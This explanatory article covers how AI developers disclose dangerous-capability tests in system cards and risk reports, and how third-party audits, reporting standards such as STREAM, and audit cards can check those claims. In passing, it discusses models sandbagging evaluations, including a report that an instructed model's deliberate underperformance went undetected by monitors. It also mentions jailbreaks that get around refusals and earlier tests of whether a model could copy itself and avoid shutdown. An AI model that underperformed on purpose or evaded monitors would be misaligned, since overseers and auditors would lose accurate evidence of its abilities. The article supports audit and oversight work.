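# Developer disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities and its use in third-party audits

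## What developers disclose and what an auditor has to check

AI developers publish documents about the models they release. For the most capable models, these now cover the harm a model could help someone do. They report how the model scored in tests of weapons knowledge and hacking, what protections surround it, and how much risk the developer thinks remains. Customers, governments and researchers rely on these documents but mostly have no way to check them. A third-party audit is meant to provide that check by having an outside body compare a developer's claims or practices with evidence or a standard.

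The model card, which researchers proposed in 2019, is the oldest of the documents. It gives a structured summary of one trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. The card for a speech-recognition model, for example, might list error rates by accent. A system card is longer and describes a model as deployed, including its dangerous-capability tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the names overlap in practice, since many model cards discuss the surrounding system and vice versa.

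A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, provides for one every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some that only staff use. The company also publishes a system card with each new model to explain what that model changes in the latest risk report. Anyone who wants the company's full reasoning about a single model has to read both documents.

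### Abilities, thresholds and safeguards

A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

Developers usually decide in advance on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach this level.

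A safeguard limits the use of a capability. Developers can train the model to refuse, run a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them), or vet users. Safeguards can change while the capability stays the same. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. It offers Mythos, with looser limits, to people and organisations it has vetted.

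To measure a model's ability, testers have to get past its refusals. Many use a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests, which will attempt a virology task that the public version would refuse. They also need elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do in a test, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For a hacking task, elicitation might involve giving the model a command line, trying several prompts, allowing repeated attempts or training it further on similar problems.

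### Three kinds of claim

When developers write about danger, they mostly make one of three claims: that the model cannot do something dangerous, that it can but safeguards prevent it from doing so, or that the company follows the procedure it describes. Evidence that settles one claim can be nearly useless for another.

A developer may claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic, for example, wrote in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning that the model could not replace the scarce specialists such a project would need. The evidence for such a claim is that testers seriously tried to make the model succeed and failed. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to try. The one that requires the fewest resources is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe.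 Testers can also pick a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique, and see whether the model supplies it. The most direct method, which requires many resources, is to simulate a long stretch of the attack and compare how often participants using the model succeed with how often a group working without it does.

A low score can also mean that the model refused or that it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In July 2026, Anthropic distinguished refusal from inability when it tested whether two versions of Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on their own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability required, and the fully trained public version refused. Only the helpful-only result supports a claim of inability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the work.

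When a model has the ability, or might have it, the developer's case for safety rests on the safeguards instead. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It argues that classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and security against theft of the weights keep the risk low, though not negligible. Asking the model more biology questions would do little to test that argument. An auditor needs people to attack the safeguards, figures on how many harmful requests get past the classifiers, a list of who holds exemptions, and some assurance that nobody can steal the weights and run them without safeguards.

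Which layer of safeguards a test covers also matters. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra without the safeguards it uses in production, and notes that the results therefore measure only one of several layers. This is a sensible way to study refusal training, but it doesn't show how well all the layers work together, which is what a safeguard claim is about. That question becomes more important as models improve, because Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the right mitigations are in place.

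To check claims about procedure, an auditor needs records. If a company says that it tests every model before release and that a named officer approves the result, an auditor can ask for the test logs, the dated approval and the minutes, and can interview staff about what happened when a deadline was close. Anthropic commits to commissioning a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept to its policy's main procedural commitments, and states that the review will not judge substantive outcomes. A company that faithfully followed a poor procedure could pass such a review with a dangerous model on the market.

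### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluation, verification and audit, terms that people in the field use loosely. An evaluation measures or characterises some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. A verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives others assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. Setting a model a hundred hacking problems is an evaluation. Checking that the developer set it a hundred problems, and that it solved the number stated in the system card, is a verification. An audit may use both to reach a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment was growing as of December 2025, but that none of it yet amounted to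 frontier AI auditing in their full sense.

Audits also differ in what they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. The paper covers audit teams that report to a company's own board, but the division works equally well for outside auditors.

A model-level audit tests what the model can do and whether its refusals and classifiers hold up under attack. It gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it is the most expensive kind of audit, and its findings go out of date fastest because people keep inventing new jailbreaks and prompting methods. It does not protect against theft of the weights.

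A system-level audit examines the safeguards around a deployed model, including access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response and the security of the weights. An auditor might check whether an alert about suspicious use reaches a person who can act on it. These safeguards change more slowly than models do, and ordinary security auditors have many of the skills needed to audit them.

A governance-level audit examines who can approve a release, who can stop one, and how an employee's objection reaches the board. Its findings stay valid the longest and are the least expensive to produce, but they don't include any measurements of the model.

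The earlier *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes governance, model and application audits, and argues that they give effective assurance only when coordinated. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should assess the company as a whole, because an auditor can be right about one component and wrong about the overall risk. For example, a company might protect its public product well but store its model weights insecurely. Their argument is persuasive if the goal is to find out how safe a company is. A narrower audit is enough to check a single claim in a system card, provided that nobody treats the result as an assessment of the whole company.

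How much an auditor can check depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or its written reasoning. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and its activations, the values it computes as it runs. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

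### From the published claim to the model in use

Suppose a developer releases a model named Heron (the model and all figures about it here are invented). In the system card, the developer writes, "Heron cannot break into a simulated company network and copy the customer database without human help," and reports below this that Heron had no successes in 50 attempts. An auditor who wants to know whether the public can rely on that sentence has three things to check.

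One gap lies between the published claim and the evidence behind it. The auditor asks for the record of all 50 attempts and finds that the simulated network never started in ten of them and that Heron refused at the outset in eight more. The scoring program counted all 18 as failures. That leaves 32 real attempts, in three of which Heron had reached the database server when its time ran out. The published figure of no successes in 50 attempts is therefore accurate but misleading. Even taken at face value, no successes in 50 independent attempts is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent. With 32 attempts, the limit rises to about 9 per cent. An attacker can keep trying, and someone with a 5 per cent chance each time would have about a 92 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 50 tries.

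Developers sometimes set up tests incorrectly. OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a set of health evaluations 19 days after release because it had misconfigured them, and the error came to light because the company disclosed it. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Publishing more would narrow this gap but not close it, because a complete record of a nearly successful attack could help an attacker. Anthropic allows redactions in its risk reports for public safety, legal compliance, intellectual property and privacy, and commits to disclosing that each one exists. Someone outside the company still has to read the redacted material.

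A developer's tests may also leave out conditions under which the model could be used. Heron's developer gave it a plain command line, a standard prompt and two hours. The auditor uses the helpful-only version, adds specialist hacking tools and a program that keeps notes between steps, and allows ten hours. Heron now copies the database in four of 40 attempts. The developer's result therefore supports only the much narrower claim that Heron did not complete the task in two hours with basic tools. The auditor has found some of the capability's activation conditions, meaning everything that must hold for it to be usable, from the model version and its tools to the user's permissions. OpenAI's statement about Astra includes such a condition, saying that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access".

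No auditor can test every combination of requests. A user might split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several conversations. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms in evaluations. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the company's monitors did not detect it, so an auditor cannot rule out sandbagging merely because monitors raise no alarm. The result is not evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted, because OpenAI had asked for the behaviour and its other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

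The model tested may also differ from the model in use. The developer tested Heron in May, trained it for another six weeks and released it in July. In August it gave the public version a web browser. One large customer has a copy with the hacking classifier switched off. The auditor's findings on the May version may not apply to any of the later ones. Real system cards contain milder cases. Anthropic took several of its published biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered the later model's scores. Anthropic says the snapshot is representative, which is plausible, but an outsider cannot confirm it from the card.

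Brundage and colleagues call what happened to Heron in August configuration drift. Filters, tools, system prompts or the routing of requests between models change after a test, and the test result no longer applies to the product, even if the weights are the same. The customer's copy is a case of what they call portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the best-known or best-behaved version and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. They propose that each audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A finding based on the May tests would have lapsed in August at the latest, when the browser arrived, and stayed lapsed until someone ran the attack again.

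## Documentation templates, from the 2019 model card to STREAM

A reader can tell that a test result no longer applies only if the developer recorded which version of the model it tested, with which tools and under which safeguards. Documentation templates list these facts so that developers record them consistently and readers notice when one is missing. The best-known template came out of fairness research and was not designed with weapons or hacking in mind. Newer templates cover dangerous-capability tests directly. Several research groups have measured how much of this information developers publish.

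### The 2019 model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a document of one or two pages with every model they release. The paper, which went online in October 2018 and was presented at a conference in January 2019, followed a series of failures that came to light only once models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She went on to show that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and customers had little documentation that could have warned them.

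The 2019 model card template has nine sections. The first gives details of the model, such as its developer, date, version and licence. The second covers the intended uses and users, and the uses the developer considers out of scope. The third lists factors that might change the model's performance, including the people in front of the camera, the camera and the lighting. In the next four, the developer explains which measures of error it chose, describes the evaluation data and the training data, and reports results separately for each group of people and for combinations of groups. The last two cover ethical considerations and caveats.

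"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two worked examples, one of which is a card for a program that detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The card lists three intended uses: adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding smiling photos automatically. It lists detecting emotion as out of scope, because the people who labelled the photographs went by appearance and could not know what anyone felt. The card reports four error rates from tests on a public collection of celebrity photographs, broken down by age and gender, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

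The breakdown exposed a problem that an overall score would have hidden. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men overall than among women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* suggests that the program might suit an application that picks out "fun moments" but not one with a diverse group of users. It also notes that the photographs are not labelled by skin type, a known source of error.

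"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also includes a card for a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The card compares the program's first version, which performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with its fifth, which did much better. A customer using one version would have been badly misinformed by the results for the other.

### Why intended use says little about misuse

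The form suits a buyer who wants to know whether a model will do a job. It is much less useful to someone worried about attackers, because they ignore intended use. The developer of a chemistry assistant might write that the product is for students and drug researchers, and that weapons work is out of scope. That statement may matter in court, but a reader can't learn from it whether the model could explain how to make a nerve agent, or how well.

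The section on test results wouldn't help much either. Error rates on representative data describe what ordinary users can expect on average. An attacker chooses the questions, asks them many times, keeps the best answer and looks for ways around the refusals. The relevant figure for an attacker is therefore closer to the model's best performance than to its average.

Under ethical considerations, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. But a developer can complete that section without running any tests. General-purpose language models made this problem worse, because their developers cannot list in advance what people will do with them.

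OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 was an early move from reflecting on risks to testing for them. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, try to get harmful output from early versions of the model, and it published examples of the results. It also let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, test whether the model could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The centre found the model ineffective at these tasks, but OpenAI disclosed that the centre had not been able to train the model further for the tests and had not tested the final version. Dangerous-capability tests then became a regular part of system cards, but each company still decided how much to say about how it ran them.

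### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting that information about benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. These benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on drafts. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer earns half a point on a criterion for supplying a stated minimum of information and a full point for also supplying all or most of the rest. Some criteria are alternatives, so a single evaluation has to meet at most 23. Only information in the model report counts, so that readers don't have to search for it in other papers.

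The first group concerns the threat. The developer states which capability the test measures, who might misuse that capability and how. In the standard's sample text, the threat is a small group with no more than undergraduate training and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer also states what score would be strong evidence that the capability is present or absent, and whether it fixed that score before running the test. It publishes at least one question with a sample answer, blacking out hazardous details where necessary.

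The second group covers how the test was built and graded. The developer gives the number of questions, the answer format and the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key. If the answers are open-ended, it also describes the human or automated graders and how often they agreed. The answer format can change a score considerably, because the wording of multiple-choice options can help a model pick the right one.

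Under "elicitation", the developer identifies the version it tested and estimates how it differs from the released one. It also lists the active safeguards and describes the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts. In the invented Heron case, a reader would have seen from these fields that the model had only two hours and a plain command line.

The fourth group covers results. McCaslin and colleagues expect developers will usually need to report both the mean and the maximum score, because one dangerous answer can matter more than a harmless average. For full credit, the developer must also report a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions, such as with different safeguards. The fifth group covers comparison scores, preferably from human experts. If experts took the test, the developer has to report how many there were, how it recruited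 them, how long they had and what they could look up. If it has no human scores, it has to explain why and offer another point of reference.

The last group of criteria, which a developer completes once for the whole report, covers interpretation. The developer states its conclusion about the risk, which evidence mattered most, and what results would have changed that conclusion. It also states how it expects performance to change over the next three to six months and how long its safety team had to consider the results before release. It must also disclose any notable disagreement. The sample text for this criterion describes how management responded when three of a team's eight members objected to the risk rating.

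Some of this information could help an attacker. A developer can leave it out without losing points if it shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues still consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

### Scoring one result from a real card

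In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM. For most evaluations, two of them graded independently, then all three settled the differences and invited the companies to object. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, so the grades show only how far ordinary practice was from the standard.

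OpenAI's account of its results on the Virology Capabilities Test shows how the grading works. The test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its earlier model o1. The account and the rest of the report receive the following grades on seven of the criteria.

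| STREAM criterion | What OpenAI reported | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question and answer | None | 0 |
| Answer format, and any departure from the designer's method | Multiple choice with one correct option; nothing on how this affects the score | 0.5 |
| Elicitation | Less than the required minimum | 0 |
| Main result | 59 per cent | At least 0.5 |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | No confidence interval | 0 |
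| Human performance | A human score for comparison | At least 0.5 |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | None | 0 |

The grade for answer format is debatable, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. But the format mattered a great deal. SecureBio recommends asking the model to pick out every correct option, which is much harder than finding a single one. When SecureBio tested the models this way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Both may already have reached the ceiling of the easier format. The two sets of questions also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole difference in results. Someone who had only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, and a sentence or two about the format would have given them reason to doubt that.

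Reed and colleagues found a similar problem in the Gemini report, where Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. They added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts had taken the harder version. In the Claude report, Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but printed no sample, so readers could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning a complicated procedure.

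OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 evaluation and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's highest count for any evaluation was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one company or another, which suggests that developers could improve a lot by copying each other. No company met the other seven, which include sample questions, detailed elicitation methods and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report was probably worse. They also had the impression that reporting was improving, and the results are now more than a year old.

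### Audit cards

STREAM has little to say about the people who run a test. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a second form for that purpose, which an auditor can publish separately or as part of a system card. It has six parts:

- **Who** carried out the audit, with their expertise and background.
- **What** they examined, including the model version, the risks they had in mind and the changes that would make their findings obsolete.
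- **How** they tested it and how readers should interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources**, meaning whether they had black-box, grey-box or white-box access, and how much time, money and computing power.
- **Integrity**, which covers how the developer chose the auditors, who paid them, any conflicts of interest and any limits on what they could publish.
- **Review**, meaning who checked the work and how others can send corrections.

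Throughout the form, auditors are supposed to justify their choices and to state their assumptions and limitations.

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "An outside laboratory found no serious hacking ability." An audit card might add that the laboratory had two people, five days and access only to the public version, and that the developer paid it and could veto parts of its report. The finding might still be right, but a reader would put much less weight on it. The entry on obsolescence would serve the same purpose as the automatic expiry of findings that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

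To see how much of this auditors and developers already disclosed, Staufer and Yang's team graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each part 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined and 1.15 for how they did it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, and no report scored above 1 on either of those. Only three reports contained anything about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and these mostly described the people who supplied human scores for comparison. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete.

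Part of the reason may be that hardly anyone asks for this information. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the team read, only two required or recommended reporting on access and resources, and eight on integrity. The team also interviewed ten evaluation experts. Three described a tension between the time an audit needs and the commercial pressure to release models quickly, and four thought evaluators would welcome guidance on how long an audit should last.

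### How much developers disclose in practice

Many people use language models through agents, products that can browse websites, edit files or use other software with limited supervision. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents. They used public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, and did not test the agents. Seven team members filled in the entries, a second person checked each one, and the companies had four weeks to send corrections. Leon Staufer also led the audit cards project.

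The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17 per cent), but the share was 56 per cent among the 240 entries on safety. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. Claude Code was the only agent with information under all eight safety headings, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information under one.

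Many of the companies build their agents on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers have usually published system cards. A model's system card is a poor substitute for one about the agent. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer points out that much of an agent's behaviour comes from its planning, tools and memory, which the model's developer may never have tested. A company with an empty entry in the index may have run tests and kept the results private. Only four companies sent substantive comments, so private testing could be more common than the index suggests.

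A broader survey of the companies that develop the models had similar results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from their training data sources to their policies for users. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney both scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

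The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies. They also had to gather the information themselves for six developers, whereas in 2024 every company submitted a report. Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The total score is not very informative about dangerous capabilities, because only ten of the 100 indicators concern risks and the measures against them. A company could disclose nothing on those ten and still score 90. The study's findings about testing are more useful. Wan and colleagues found that developers commonly publish the results of risk evaluations but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its capability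 tests, so readers can't rule out that a model had seen some of the answers in training.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring. Their program searches the web for documentation on a model, and three language models then vote on whether each topic is present in detail, only mentioned or absent. It processed 50 models for less than $3. Developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most scored below 60. Documentation of deceptive behaviour had the largest gaps, with the 50 models losing 148 of 200 points. Mamirov and colleagues also read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use a model. An auditor who wanted to compare those cards would first have to work out which sections corresponded.

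Unlike the others, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. For the summer 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C+ in risk assessment, a category of six indicators that includes dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside testing before release.

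The same three leading companies received B+ or B- for information sharing, so the panel thought better of their openness than of their testing. The grades for the two areas are not strictly comparable, because information sharing covers matters such as system prompts and public policy. Companies could also gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. Panel members could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The grades are best read more as informed opinions, with the evidence attached, than as measurements.

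Documentation can also come too late to help a model's first users. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. The company had described the March release as experimental and had said that documentation would follow, but people were already using the model. The version of the report that Reed and colleagues graded was dated 27 June. Under the transparency index, a developer earns the point for evaluating risks only if it tests the model before release and discloses the results at release.

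### Do fuller templates reward length?

With any of these forms, a developer could address every heading at length and earn a high score while providing little evidence that its model is safe. Completing the forms also takes time away from testing, which the audit-card team concedes could be a serious burden for small organisations.

The scores for xAI suggest that the worry is justified for some of the indices. The company was among the leaders in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, tied for last place in the transparency index of the same month, and received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute half a year later. Some of the discrepancy comes from the different dates, and some from the fact that Mamirov and colleagues scored individual models while the other two groups scored companies. But most of it probably comes from what each group counted. Mamirov and colleagues checked whether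 the documentation covered topics such as jailbreaks and cyber risk, and in how much detail. They found that xAI's documents for Grok 4.1 heavily emphasised refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, which carry a lot of weight in their scheme. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked what the testing covered and whether it affected decisions. They criticised xAI for providing no data on whether its models could do AI research, and for having no procedure that linked dangerous results to release decisions.

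The automated scheme also awards four points for describing the model's architecture and one for reporting the results of red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The paper acknowledges that developers might tailor their writing to raise their score. The scheme also shows signs of carelessness, as the paper says it has 23 subsections but its table lists 36. A score of 80 per cent is decent evidence only that a developer wrote about most of the topics.

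The objection applies less to STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues removed criteria whose value to a reader was unclear and replaced vague questions with specific ones. For example, instead of asking how a developer designed a test, they ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independent checked the answers. They found that a developer can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences, and their blank template is only three pages long. The information missing from the o3 and Gemini reports would also have taken little space. A note on the answer format and a column of human scores would have changed how a reader understood the results.

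The standard still checks only how an evaluation is reported. McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer can comply fully while relying on a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it describes the evaluation well enough for others to see the flaws. Readers can spot a weak prompt or an easy answer format from the description, but not a mistake that the developer doesn't know about or has decided to hide. Heron's developer could have reported 50 runs, no successes and a confidence interval from zero to 6 per cent, and earned full marks for uncertainty, while the 18 runs in which Heron never attempted the task would have appeared only in the logs.

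## How two system cards of September 2026 support their capability claims

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Each company treated its model as able to help people with little training make known biological or chemical weapons, but not as able to give experts the help they would need to make new ones. The second judgement matters more, because a model that could give experts that help would need stronger safeguards.

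A reader can check some of the steps behind these decisions using public documents. An auditor could check other steps only with non-public material, such as test questions or transcripts. The remaining steps depend on a judgement for which the company has published no rule, so a reader has to take them on trust.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. CB-1 is the company's threshold for known weapons, and CB-2 is its threshold for novel ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace scarce specialists. These definitions are public, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing Opus 5.5 with older models should first check that Anthropic used the same wording for both.

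In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic supports the finding mainly by comparing the model with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The summary gives no scores for these tests, so much of the case depends on the evidence about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below CB-2, with some uncertainty, three weeks earlier.

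That evidence came largely from experts and non-experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 on weapons-related problems and assessed its help. They found that the model lacked strategic judgement, did not produce ideas at an expert's level and gave technical guidance with misplaced confidence. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons, so one person's standards can change the result. An auditor with the transcripts, unlike a reader of the card, could ask other specialists to grade the answers without telling them which model wrote them.

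Anthropic also ran automated tests, including one in which Mythos 5.1 had to model and design RNA sequences. The company told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. It gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A weak result is evidence only that the model can't do the task within those limits. Testing it with several different limits would show whether its scores were still improving when it reached them.

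The words "modestly" and "several" in the summary of the Opus 5.5 finding need an auditor's attention. If a company compares each model only with the one before, a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one without any single comparison causing concern. Anthropic partly addresses this by also checking whether specific weaknesses persisted, which doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. But it wrote that Opus 5.5 had failed to improve on "several" of them, which leaves open whether it improved on the others. An auditor would ask for the full list and for how many of the weaknesses a model could overcome before Anthropic changed its conclusion.

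Outside testing adds little to the finding on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days through an API, the interface that software developers use. It tested whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not test weapons knowledge. In its executive summary, Anthropic cites external testing for its finding on AI research but not for the weapons finding.

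Even on AI research, the outside support is weaker than it may look. Anthropic wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, since a short test can fail to contradict a conclusion without confirming it. METR also disclosed facts that an audit card would record: it worked unpaid, it wrote the first draft of its summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

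### GPT-6 Astra and biological weapons

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI placed Astra at High. The company tests mainly for biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones.

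For the High level, OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment fails. Four tests measure this skill, each with a cut-off based on human experts.

| Test | Basis of the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology, 322 questions | Strong performance among 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
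| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because Astra refused some questions. OpenAI counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper limit on what the model might know. On the test of unwritten knowledge, this choice decides whether Astra reaches the cut-off of 48 out of 60. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, and counting its 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct raises the score to 54. To reach the cut-off, it would have needed to know the answers to at least ten of those 16 questions, which is plausible but unproven.

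With that adjustment, Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. But the company suspects that the last two tests in the table are saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and may retire both. On the other two, Astra scored far above the cut-off in virology and clearly below it on published procedures, so counting passes and failures does not settle whether the model is High. OpenAI notes that laboratory studies with human participants could still change its conclusion. Since its judgement led to more safeguards, an error would mostly inconvenience legitimate users.

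The virology result is also the easiest to believe. OpenAI tested Astra with SecureBio's harder answer format, which it had not used for o3. SecureBio also tested a pre-release version of Astra, which scored 57.8 per cent when refused questions were left out. If OpenAI counted refused questions as zero, leaving them out would bring its own result to about 60 per cent. The two testers therefore reached similar results, although SecureBio's comes to the public through OpenAI's own card.

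For the Critical level, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments, on the theory that someone designing a new pathogen would need that skill. It used a helpful-only version where refusals might have interfered. None of the experiments was itself a weapons task:

- Astra predicted how well altered versions of a virus used as a delivery vehicle in medicine would assemble. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the real one, where 1 would be perfect. The cut-off was 0.600.
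- It predicted how single changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function, and scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60.
- On cell entry by bat coronaviruses, its best score was 0.45 and the cut-off was 0.75.
- On mutations in a virus that infects bacteria, a lower score is better. Astra's best was 12.58, and it would have needed 9.40.

OpenAI describes the cut-offs as preliminary and says those for the three newest tests were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set those three. It does not say whether it fixed the numbers before seeing Astra's scores. The timing hardly matters for three of the tests, because Astra missed their cut-offs by a wide margin. Astra came closer on the assembly test. A simple baseline program scored 0.288, and Astra covered about three quarters of the distance from that score to the cut-off. Astra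 would have crossed a cut-off of 0.5.

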